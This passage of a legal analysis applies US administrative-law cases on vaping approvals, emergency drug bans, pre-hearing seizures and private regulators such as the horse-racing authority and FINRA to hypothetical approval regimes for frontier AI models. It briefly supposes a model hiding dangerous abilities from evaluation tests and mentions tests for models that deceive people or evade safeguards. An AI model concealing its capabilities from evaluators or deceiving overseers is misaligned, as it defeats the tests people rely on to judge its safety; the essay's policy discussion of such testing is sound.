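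Wilson's answer works only if companies know which products need approval. The maker of Candy King vaping liquids argued in another case that its nicotine-free versions were not tobacco products, and lost largely because it had described them as tobacco products in its own applications. AI developers could have many more such disputes. Congress might cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the agency add others, and *Big Time Vapes* would help defend that power. But "artificial intelligence" is a much broader category than "made or derived from tobacco" and could include spam filters, so Congress would need a narrower one, such as general-purpose models that perform well at specified dangerous tasks.

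### Shifting advice about evidence

In 2018 the FDA told vaping companies that it would not require any specific studies, and in 2019 it said they would not need long-term ones. It also urged them to submit marketing plans explaining how they would keep their products away from minors, and described those plans as critical to its review. By the September 2020 deadline, more than 500 companies had applied to sell over 6.5 million products.

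The following July, FDA officials wrote in an internal memo that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it lacked either a randomized trial or a study that followed users over time. A second memo in August allowed other strong evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency then began refusing flavored products unless companies had reliable evidence that the products helped adults stop or reduce smoking more than tobacco-flavored ones did. It skipped evaluating the companies' marketing plans "for the sake of efficiency".

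Two companies challenged the FDA's refusals to approve their vaping liquids. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for them, finding that the FDA had acted arbitrarily by changing its requirements after they had applied (Justia, *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA*, 2024).

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), all nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with most of that ruling. Justice Alito applied the "change-in-position" doctrine, which lets an agency change its policy if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives good reasons and considers how far people relied on the old policy. He found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier advice, because the agency had asked for rigorous evidence throughout and Congress had expected it to compare products. But he also described the FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance" and unwilling or unable to say exactly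 what it wanted. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to reject that description.

The FDA's failure to consider the marketing plans was harder to defend. The agency did not dispute that it had called the plans critical and then ignored them, but it argued that the mistake was harmless because it had already refused companies with very similar plans. The justices told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider this point. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) notes that they gave the court little additional guidance. The justices also left open whether the FDA should have adopted its comparison requirement through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's objections.

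The Court's holdings in *Wages* concern the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act. They do not resolve the due process claim that the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, put first in its brief. The group argued that the FDA had not given the companies fair notice of the requirements (WLF 2024).

Due process requires fair notice before the government punishes someone. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against Fox and ABC because the FCC had announced its stricter policy on isolated swearing and brief nudity only after the broadcasts. ABC and its affiliates faced about $1.24 million in fines over a scene of about seven seconds. The vaping companies, by contrast, were asking for permission to sell in future, and they could run the missing study and apply again. Their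 constitutional claim is therefore much weaker, though the FDA's conduct is still open to criticism.

### Does a new test need public comment?

In August 2026, two appeals courts ruled nine days apart and disagreed on whether the FDA had to set its standards for vaping products through rulemaking. Huie (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Drip More LLC v. FDA*, upheld the FDA's refusal to authorize the Candy King vaping liquids. Agencies may generally develop standards while deciding individual cases unless Congress has required a rule, and Huie found no such requirement in the tobacco act.

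In *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out the FDA's refusals in seven combined cases. Judge Smith, who had also written *Big Time Vapes*, concluded that the FDA had in fact adopted a binding rule. Its reviewers rejected any flavored product without the comparison, and he found it implausible that more than a million refusals rested on materially identical facts. He called the result a de facto ban. That goes too far, since the FDA had approved a few flavored products whose makers supplied the comparison, but those approvals do not undermine his point that the requirement was binding.

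Smith also connected public comment with due process, writing that the companies had "extant and vested commercial interests" to protect. This is weak support for a constitutional right of applicants. The court decided the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, and many of the vaping companies were unusual applicants because the FDA had let them keep selling while it considered their applications. Even their interest is doubtful, since Alito wrote that a belief about an agency's future enforcement choices is not a "serious reliance interest", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). Tern would have no sales of an unreleased model to protect.

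The companies' victory was also limited. They still cannot legally sell their products, and the FDA may adopt the same requirement after taking comments, as their own lawyers explain in Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026). The disagreement between the courts may not last, since Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) predicted that the FDA would seek further review.

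Until then, the choice of court matters a lot. NicQuid's main office is outside the Fifth Circuit, but the company could sue there because a Texas retailer joined its case. If Congress copied the tobacco act's provision on where to sue, Tern could look for a Texas customer to join its case and sue there too.

### An AI regulator whose tests keep changing

Suppose Tern applies on March 1 with results from the nine tests listed on the agency's website. In May, researchers discover that a model can hide dangerous abilities from two of those tests. The agency adds a tenth test in June and refuses Tern's application in July because it doesn't include results from that test.

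Under *Wages*, Tern would probably lose if the agency had presented the nine tests as examples of useful evidence. It would have a better case if the agency had promised that passing all nine would be enough. The agency could still change its policy, and the discovery that two tests do not work would be a very good reason to do so, but it would have to admit the change, explain it and consider what Tern had spent relying on the promise.

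If due process applies at all, the most useful protection for Tern would be a chance to take the new test before the agency decides. The test might take a week, and it would keep the agency from refusing a model that could have passed. If the agency refused Tern without giving it that chance and sent it to the back of a six-month queue, Tern would have a serious argument under *Mathews*. A vaping company can often do the missing study and sell the same liquid two years later, but Tern's model might be worthless by then.

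Rulemaking is a bigger problem for the agency. It often takes a year or more, so if the Fifth Circuit's view prevailed, a test could be obsolete before it became mandatory. Mark and Scher also expect the constraints on rulemaking to be among the largest obstacles to AI approval. Congress can remove this obstacle because it is free to replace the usual procedure. It could let the agency add tests by published order after 14 days of comment, or immediately if an existing test has failed. But Congress should specify the dangers itself, as with the criteria in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

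Congress should also decide which tests apply to pending applications. A sensible rule would apply the tests in force on the filing date, unless the agency finds that those tests miss a serious danger and gives the developer time to complete a new one. If the agency asks for a plan to detect misuse, it should read the plan even if it expects to reject it. Wilson reports that the FDA started reviewing marketing plans after courts criticized it for skipping them. VDX's plan still failed because the only controls the FDA had found sufficient were on the device itself, such as a fingerprint lock.

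If the agency had approved Tern's model before adding the tenth test, Tern would have customers and a much stronger claim to a hearing. The agency could require Tern to take the new test, but it should explain a failing result and hear Tern's reply before withdrawing approval, unless the danger was urgent. The agency could not safely fine Tern for sales made before the test existed, because those sales were lawful at the time and a fine would create the same fair-notice problem as the FCC's penalties for old broadcasts.

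## Emergency orders: temporary drug bans and action before a hearing

When a danger is urgent, an agency may want to take a product off the market before its maker has had a chance to respond. In 1984 Congress gave the Attorney General the power to do this with new street drugs. The law is a useful comparison for AI because it describes the danger in a short phrase, lets the government act within weeks, and can send people to prison for ignoring a ban.

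### The ban on Euphoria

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, and punishes offenses involving Schedule I drugs most severely. The Attorney General can add a drug to a schedule. Under the ordinary procedure, he must ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services for a scientific evaluation, and he cannot add the drug if the Secretary recommends against it. He must also consider eight factors and give interested parties notice and a hearing. By the early 1980s, this typically took 6 to 12 months. In the meantime, traffickers could sell "designer drugs", which had much the same effects as banned drugs but a slightly different chemical composition.

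The 1984 law lets the Attorney General put a drug in Schedule I temporarily if doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". He has to consider only three of the eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and seriousness of that abuse, and the risk to public health. He must publish his reasons 30 days before the ban and consider any comments from the Secretary, who cannot veto the ban.

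A temporary ban originally lasted one year, plus six months if the ordinary procedure was under way. According to Drug Policy Facts, a 2012 law doubled both periods. The limits in the United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) are therefore two years, plus one more year under the same condition. The statute also provides that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review".

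In 1987 the Drug Enforcement Administration, acting for the Attorney General, temporarily banned a drug known as Euphoria. While the ban was in force, agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. Both were convicted, and they argued that Congress had delegated too much power. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument.

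The Toubys had conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle. Justice O'Connor called this wise, since the Court had already accepted "public interest" as one for broadcasting. Their better argument was that Congress must give more guidance when people can go to prison for breaking an agency's rule. O'Connor admitted that earlier cases were unclear about this, but she left the question open because she thought the drug law would pass even a stricter test. Besides finding an imminent hazard and considering the three factors, the Attorney General had to find, as for any Schedule I drug, that the drug had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted way for doctors to use it safely.

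Congress could authorize an AI stop order in the same way, with a short phrase describing the danger and a few specific findings. But the drug factors mostly concern abuse that has already happened. If Congress copied them, the agency could act easily once criminals were using Tern Labs' model, but it would have little evidence if the model had just been released. The law would also need to let the agency rely on tests of what the model can do.

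The Toubys also objected that the official who banned the drug also prosecuted people for making it. O'Connor answered that the separation of powers divides authority among the three branches and does not control how Congress distributes it within a branch. Under that doctrine, an AI law could therefore let a single department both issue and enforce stop orders.

### Challenging the order later

The bar on judicial review was the most worrying part of the drug law, because one purpose of an intelligible principle is to let a court check whether an official has followed it. O'Connor replied that the bar only postponed review for up to 18 months, since anyone affected could challenge a permanent ban in an appeals court. Before then, a defendant could challenge the temporary order as a defense to prosecution, which she considered sufficient. Justice Marshall went further in a concurrence that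 Justice Blackmun joined. He thought the Constitution required that defendants be able to raise this defense when the criminal law enforces an agency's standards.

The defense would be of little use to Tern, which could raise it only by continuing to sell a forbidden model and waiting to be indicted. Few companies would take that risk, and their customers and cloud providers would probably refuse to take it with them. A temporary drug ban can now last three years, so the wait for ordinary review may be twice as long as it was when O'Connor wrote.

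*Touby* is also a limited guide here because the case was about delegation, not due process, and the order banned a substance no matter who made it. An order against Tern's model would single out one company's product, and due process gives people a much stronger right to be heard about a decision aimed at them than about a general rule. If Congress copied the bar on review into an AI law, Tern could raise a due process objection, which the Toubys never did.

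### Acting first and hearing the owner afterwards

Due process ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the government takes away a significant property interest. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies and has sometimes taken a broad view of what counts as one.

In October 1906, Chicago health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse. They said the meat had gone bad, and a city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food at once. The warehouse company insisted that the poultry was wholesome and refused to hand it over. The officials then stopped all goods from entering or leaving the warehouse, which normally held about $2 million worth.

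In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it deserved a hearing before the city destroyed any poultry. It saw no need to hurry, because the poultry would keep for three months. Justice Peckham answered that someone would have to guard the barrels for those months, at some expense and perhaps without success. He thought the legislature had wide discretion to decide whether a hearing should come first. The owner could get a hearing afterwards by suing for damages, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

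The company had objected that a later trial would be unfair because the city would already have destroyed the poultry, which was the evidence. This was a good objection, and Peckham did not answer it. Tern would not have the same problem, since experts could still test a suspended model. But Tern could not count on a damages suit, because federal officials and the government now have broad immunity from such claims.

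Peckham said, however, that the decision to close the whole warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had chosen not to press that point, so the remark was not part of the ruling. Still, it suggests that an agency worried about one model should not shut down everything its developer sells.

The next case involved Nutrilite, a food supplement that nobody considered dangerous. It was made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins, and sold with mineral tablets. A sales booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, included stories about customers who had found relief from diabetes and other ailments. Food and drug officials found probable cause to believe that versions of the booklet were misleading. Under the law, that finding allowed the government to make several seizures without a hearing, and officials made eleven between September and December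 1948.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950). Justice Douglas, writing for the Court, reasoned that the officials' finding had no effect until the Attorney General decided to go to court, where the distributor could have a full hearing and combine all the cases into one trial. He compared the finding to an indictment, which a grand jury can issue without hearing the accused. He granted that multiple seizures could do irreparable damage to a business, but wrote that when only property is at stake, a hearing "at some stage" is enough. He added that Congress could decide that misleading labels did enough harm to justify fast action, even when the products themselves were harmless.

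Justice Jackson dissented over how officials had used the law. After a long trial, the lower court had found that the government brought cases in widely separated places to harass the company and hurt its business before anyone could decide whether the booklet was misleading. The product had been on sale for years with the officials' knowledge, so there was no emergency. Douglas held that the lower court had no power to review the finding of probable cause, and he did not address the evidence of harassment. Justice Frankfurter agreed with Douglas about the statute but dissented because he could not answer Jackson's argument.

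Mine closures are a better comparison for AI because Congress was trying to prevent disasters. In 1972 a dam made of coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress later required the Secretary of the Interior to immediately stop all or part of a surface mining operation if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm.

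The mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to reply within five days. A court could review a refusal. The order expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine. The operator could also demand a more formal hearing and then go to court.

A trial judge struck down these orders, partly because three of them against one company had been overturned on appeal only after the company suffered significant losses. The judge thought the criteria were too subjective and that the Secretary should have to answer requests for relief within 24 hours. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on both points in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). Congress had defined imminent danger quite carefully, by asking whether a rational person would accept exposure to the hazard for as long as it took to fix. The justices thought the three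 reversals showed that the appeals process worked. They added in a footnote that a pattern of abuse might be a different matter, but that three mistakes fell far short of a pattern.

A year earlier, in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee noted that under the same law the government only ordered a mine operator to stop a dangerous activity and did not take control of the mine. An AI stop order would usually be similar, because Tern would keep the model's weights and could go on studying or repairing the model.

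### How soon the hearing must come

A hearing "at some stage" is not always enough. Two later cases rule out suspending Tern's model now and waiting two years to hear from Tern, though they leave a lot of room for argument about what counts as prompt.

John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. In June 1976 his horse Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway, and a urine test then found a drug in its system. Barchi said he knew nothing about it, and he passed two lie-detector tests. The state presumed that a trainer had drugged the horse or failed to guard it unless he could show otherwise, and it suspended Barchi's license for 15 days. He had a right to a hearing, but the law set no date for it, gave officials 30 days after it to decide, and kept the suspension in force until they did.

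In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Barchi had a property interest in his license because the state could suspend it only if he was at fault. The state could suspend him without a hearing first because it had probable cause, and at that stage it could rely on its testing official's word even though nobody had challenged the test. But Barchi should have had a hearing and a decision "without appreciable delay" after the suspension began. Under New York's law, he could easily have served his full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the state had given no reason for the delay.

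Justice Brennan's concurrence, joined by three other justices, fits an AI developer's situation better than anything else in these cases. A horse's owner will quickly find another trainer if the first one cannot race, and often stays with the new one, so a suspension of a few days can do permanent damage. In such cases, Brennan wrote, the first decision effectively becomes the final one. He wanted a full hearing either before the suspension or immediately after it. He also doubted that the state had acted urgently, since it waited 16 days after the positive test before suspending Barchi. Justice White, writing for the Court, counted the same 16 days in the state's favor because Barchi had a chance to tell investigators his side during that time.

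The government had a much easier case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted Mallen, an Iowa bank president, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him without a hearing. Congress had given officers suspended this way the right to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60 days. It added this right in 1978, after a court struck down an earlier version of the law that provided no hearing.

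All the justices agreed that 90 days was not always too long. They considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the FDIC had made a mistake. The indictment made a mistake less likely, because an independent body had found probable cause, and it had already damaged Mallen's reputation, so the suspension probably added little harm. The justices also thought a suspended officer had an interest in a careful decision, because an agency in doubt might leave the suspension in place. They also agreed that the law did not have to guarantee live witnesses at every hearing.

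### A checklist for emergency orders

Five features of these laws are worth copying in any AI bill that allows emergency orders, such as the FRONTIER Act now before Congress. Courts have required only some of the five.

| Feature | Have courts required it? | What the cases involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defined hazard | Yes, but the definition can be broad | An "imminent hazard" in *Touby*; a fuller definition in *Hodel* |
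| A written finding | They have required a reliable factual basis, but not clearly a written one in every case | An expert's test result in *Barchi*; an indictment and written findings in *Mallen* |
| A short life | No | 30 days without a public hearing in *Hodel*; until the criminal case ended in *Mallen* |
| A quick hearing | Yes, after the suspension of a protected interest | No "appreciable delay" in *Barchi*; up to 90 days for a hearing and decision in *Mallen* |
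| A stated burden of proof | No | On the officials in *North American Cold Storage*; on the banker in *Mallen* |

A drafter should treat the written finding as required anyway. In the 1935 hot oil case, the Supreme Court counted the lack of findings against the President's order. A finding takes little work to write, and without one, Tern would have to guess what to rebut at its hearing.

The Constitution does not require an emergency order to have an expiry date, but an expiry date protects the suspended company if the agency neglects its case. Under the mining law, the order ends if officials do nothing for 30 days. Without such a limit, the company has to keep asking the agency to move its case forward.

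It is harder to tell from these cases who should bear the burden of proof. The banker had to show that he was not a threat, and the justices upheld the procedure without treating that burden as a separate problem, but he was already under indictment. A court might be less comfortable making Tern prove that its model was safe if an AI agency had acted on its own tests alone, especially since nobody can prove that a model will never help a criminal. Congress could let the agency act on probable cause and then require it to show at the hearing that the hazard more likely than not existed.

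### A suspension that lasts as long as the model's lead

Suppose Tern releases a model on March 1 and expects rivals to overtake it on July 1. On March 20 the agency suspends the model, and Tern asks for a hearing the same day. If the law copied the banking timetable, the hearing could be on April 19 and the decision on June 18. Even if Tern won, the model would have been off the market for 90 of the 122 days it expected to lead. Many customers would have moved to a rival, much like the owners of Barchi's horses.

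That loss would probably not entitle Tern to a hearing before the order. In the vitamin case, Douglas accepted that a business might suffer irreparable harm, and White allowed the state to suspend a trainer before a hearing. If the agency has good evidence that people are using Tern's model to plan an attack, a court is very unlikely to make it wait for a hearing.

But Tern would have a strong argument that 90 days is too long, because the factors that helped the FDIC would mostly help Tern. Tern would lose most of the model's value during the delay. A mistake would be more likely without a grand jury, and the order itself would be what made customers think the model was dangerous. The agency could reply that the evidence is complicated and that putting a dangerous model back on sale for even a week could be disastrous. Both arguments are serious, and no court has had to weigh them for a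 product that loses its value this quickly.

Congress could avoid much of the dispute with a faster timetable. It might require the agency to call Tern before acting, unless even a few hours' delay would be dangerous. It might also require the agency to answer a request for relief within five days, as in the mining law, and finish a full hearing within two or three weeks. An outside laboratory could repeat the agency's test during that time. If it confirmed the result, the order would have some of the independent support that the indictment provided in *Mallen*. If it got a different result, the agency would have a reason to lift the order early.

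The agency could also begin with a narrower order. If the danger is that Tern's model helps people make pathogens, Tern might be able to keep selling access while blocking those requests or limiting the model to customers it has checked. This works only if the model runs on servers Tern controls. Neither order would do much once Tern had published the weights, so the agency has a much better reason to act before publication than after.

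## Private regulators: horse racing, securities and a proposed industry body for AI

Congress sometimes gives part of a regulator's job to a private body, often because people in an industry know more about it than civil servants do. Courts call this private delegation and allow it mainly where a public agency keeps control. How much control is enough matters for AI because in 2026 several of the most powerful people in the field backed a private body that would test frontier models before release.

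### Two coal laws

In 1935 Congress let coal companies help regulate one another. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the limits applied to every company that had joined the industry's code. Joining was voluntary in theory, but every company owed a heavy tax, and only members got most of it back.

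The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Justice Sutherland called it "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because Congress had given power to private companies whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. He also said it denied due process.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's supervision and the commission set the prices.

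Justice Kagan relied on both cases in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* when she rejected the claim that a private company was setting the charge on phone bills. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review what it does. It checked the company's forecasts before publishing a rate. It then had 14 days to make further changes, after which the rate counted as approved. An AI agency could probably use a similar deadline for a private evaluator's results, as long as agency staff had looked at them first.

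Justice Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that the ban on private delegation is a separate doctrine. She wrote that nothing in the Constitution's text seems to support a blanket ban, and cited recent scholarship that finds little basis for one in history or precedent. *Carter Coal* gives her some support because Sutherland relied on due process, which would protect a company from regulation by its rivals even without a separate doctrine. But no other justice joined her concurrence, and lower courts have to keep applying the doctrine.

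### Who writes the rules of horse racing

Kagan had a fairly easy case because the private company was doing arithmetic. The private regulator of horse racing makes policy.

Thirty-eight states each regulated horse racing in their own way until Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020. The Act put a private nonprofit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (the Racing Authority), in charge of doping, medication and track safety in thoroughbred racing. The Racing Authority drafts the rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them.

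Under the original act, the FTC had to approve any rule the Racing Authority proposed if it was consistent with the act and with rules the FTC had already approved. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck the act down in 2022 because it let a private company make the final decisions on policy.

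Later that year, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Racing Authority's rules. Congress borrowed this language from the law that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise private regulators of the securities industry.

The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all concluded that the amendment had solved the problem with rulemaking. All three found it decisive that the FTC could now change a rule simply because it disagreed with the policy. The challengers objected that a bad rule might take effect before the FTC could replace it. The judges replied that the FTC could prevent this by postponing the effective dates of new rules.

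The FTC does not appoint the Racing Authority's board or approve its budget, whereas the FCC does both for the phone company. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Fifth Circuit's latest ruling, Duncan (2026) considered this difference much less important than the FTC's final say over the rules. Congress could therefore let a private body draft the tests for AI models if a public agency had to approve the tests and could rewrite them.

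### Who enforces them

The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The Racing Authority, mostly through another private organization that it hires, can search stables, subpoena records, bring charges, impose fines and suspend people from the sport. By June 2026 it had listed more than 3,300 rulings. Anyone it penalizes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC for review, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

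One veterinarian forgot to clear out his trailer and still had two buckets of a substance two weeks after it became illegal. The Racing Authority's investigators found the buckets when they searched the trailer. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, although everyone accepted that he had bought the substance before it became illegal and had not tried to use it on a horse. The administrative law judge upheld the penalties, and the FTC declined to review them.

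The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions in 2023. The Fifth Circuit struck them down in July 2024, and the Eighth Circuit upheld them that September. On June 30, 2025, three days after deciding the phone case, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments without ruling on which court was right, and told the courts to reconsider them in light of that case.

The two courts that have ruled since both kept their earlier positions. In the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), Chief Judge Sutton relied on the FTC's power to reverse any sanction and to control enforcement through its own rules. He thought the FTC could even require the Racing Authority to ask permission before starting an investigation. The Racing Authority had already proposed a rule requiring it to get the FTC's approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a lawsuit.

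Sutton also relied on the fact that the challengers wanted to invalidate the enforcement provisions for everybody, so they had to show that no use of those provisions could be lawful. He gave the example of a jockey caught on camera whipping a horse too much. No search is needed in that case, and the FTC can review the penalty in full.

Judge Duncan reached the opposite conclusion for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, mainly because a private company could start and run a case without the FTC's permission. He imagined a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, which the police department and the mayor can review later. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, he reasoned. Review also doesn't help people who settle before their cases reach the FTC. The FTC has no role when the Racing Authority asks a court for an injunction, although the Racing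 Authority had never used this power by the time of Sutton's opinion.

Duncan did not think the FTC could fix any of this by rule, because Congress had assigned investigations and lawsuits to the Racing Authority. This is the weakest part of his opinion, since Congress let the FTC add rules "in furtherance of the purposes" of the act, which seems broad enough to cover a rule requiring permission for searches. Sutton's jockey is also hard for him to explain. But Duncan has the better argument about investigations, because an agency cannot undo a search the way it can refund a fine.

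The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision when Duncan wrote. Hegarty (2026), in *Court of Appeals strikes a blow to HISA*, noted that the Fifth Circuit's ruling set up a possible Supreme Court case. The drafters of an AI law could avoid the dispute by requiring a public agency to approve every subpoena, search and lawsuit a private body proposes.

### Regulation by a competitor

Agency supervision does not always resolve the due process objection in *Carter Coal* that companies should not regulate their rivals. The most important modern example involves Amtrak, the national passenger railroad.

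Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that belong to freight railroads. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards for passenger trains together. If trains kept running late, a freight railroad could face a federal investigation and have to pay Amtrak damages for failing to give its trains priority. If Amtrak and the agency could not agree on the standards, either could request binding arbitration.

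In 2013, the D.C. Circuit struck down Amtrak's role in regulating freight railroads as a delegation of government power to a private body. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, because it considered Amtrak part of the government for this purpose, and sent the case back. The D.C. Circuit then found another defect in *Association of American Railroads v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016). Judge Brown wrote that due process forbids the government to let a self-interested body regulate its competitors, even if that body is public. Congress had told Amtrak to operate as a for-profit company, and it competed with the freight railroads for use of the same tracks. The Federal Railroad Administration could not restrain Amtrak effectively because an arbitrator could overrule the agency.

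In 2018 the court decided that it needed to remove only the arbitration provision. Without an arbitrator, the agency could refuse any standard it thought unfair, so Amtrak could no longer impose its own standards. The agency's veto therefore mattered to the due process question too.

The horse owners and trainers raised a similar objection to the Racing Authority, and Duncan rejected it. The act bars from the board anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers and anyone who sells goods or services to the horses' owners. It also bars these people's employees and close relatives. The challengers pointed to the professional backgrounds of several board and committee members but offered no evidence that any of them stood to gain.

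An AI body would be harder to defend if the leading developers helped to run it. Suppose an employee of Tern Labs' closest rival sits on the panel that decides whether Tern's model has passed. Every week of delay helps the rival, so Tern would have a strong objection even if the employee were honest. Congress could exclude developers' employees from decisions about individual models. It would be harder to keep them from writing the tests, because their knowledge is a main reason to have a private body. A large developer might favor a test that costs $20 million to run, knowing that its smaller competitors could not afford it. An agency that could rewrite the test would give those competitors some protection.

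### The proposal for a "FINRA for AI"

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under SEC supervision. Brokers must join to do business with the public, and the industry funds FINRA.

Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026 and that Google adopted the idea in June. Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made it famous in July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for a standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the plan.

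The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the new body. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

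Hassabis would start with voluntary tests. Developers would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would update the tests often, perhaps every three months at first, and eventually keep some of its own tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

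The voluntary stage raises few constitutional problems because a developer can ignore the result. Once passing is compulsory, the scheme becomes an approval regime, and it matters a great deal who decides that a model has failed.

Thomas would give a larger role to a public agency, built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department. Most of the private body's board members would come from outside the industry, and developers would elect the rest. Every rule the private body wrote would need the agency's approval, and the agency could write its own rules if the body did a poor job. The agency would also hear appeals and could enforce the rules itself. These powers would help the scheme survive a private delegation challenge. They resemble the powers that Duncan found in the SEC but not in the FTC. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take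 over enforcement from FINRA and remove FINRA's directors for cause. FINRA also cannot sue people in federal court to enforce the securities laws. Duncan did not decide whether these limits on FINRA are enough to make it constitutional.

The plan has since lost momentum. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and that the accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. Trump has also ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. But Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman who leads a new federal task force on AI, has pointed to financial regulation as an example of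 government and industry working out risk models together.

### When later review comes too late

FINRA's dispute with the brokerage firm Alpine Securities shows what could go wrong. FINRA accused Alpine of violating an order to stop certain practices and began a fast proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business at once. The SEC could review the decision afterwards, but that might have been too late to save the firm.

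In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case. It concluded that Alpine would probably win its private delegation claim, because expulsion without that review would let a private body make a decision that the government could not effectively reverse. The court let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue, though Judge Walker, dissenting in part, would have stopped it.

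The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow, and Alpine has done badly in court since. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that a trial judge found in April that Alpine and another firm had failed to plead most of their constitutional claims adequately, and that their remaining claim, about the right to a jury, belonged in an appeals court. But the Sixth Circuit, which upheld the racing law, accepted *Alpine* as an example of a challenge that could succeed if the Racing Authority forced a company to shut down before the FTC could act.

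An AI approval regime could create the same problem even if no one issues an order. Suppose the private body fails Tern's model on April 1, and the supervising agency takes until July to hear the appeal. Tern cannot sell the model in the meantime, so the private decision takes effect before the agency reviews it, and rivals may catch up while Tern waits. Tern is better off than Alpine because it can keep selling its older models, and a court might think that is enough to distinguish the two cases. A startup with only one model would have a much stronger case.

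Thomas would let developers appeal to the private body's board, then to the agency and then to a court. That order is sensible for fines but too slow for release decisions. Congress could instead have the private body send its test results and a recommendation to the agency, which would approve or refuse the model within perhaps two weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private evaluators called independent verification organizations (IVOs). They would also be safer from this objection if a public official had to act before their findings could stop a release.

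### Who appoints the regulators?

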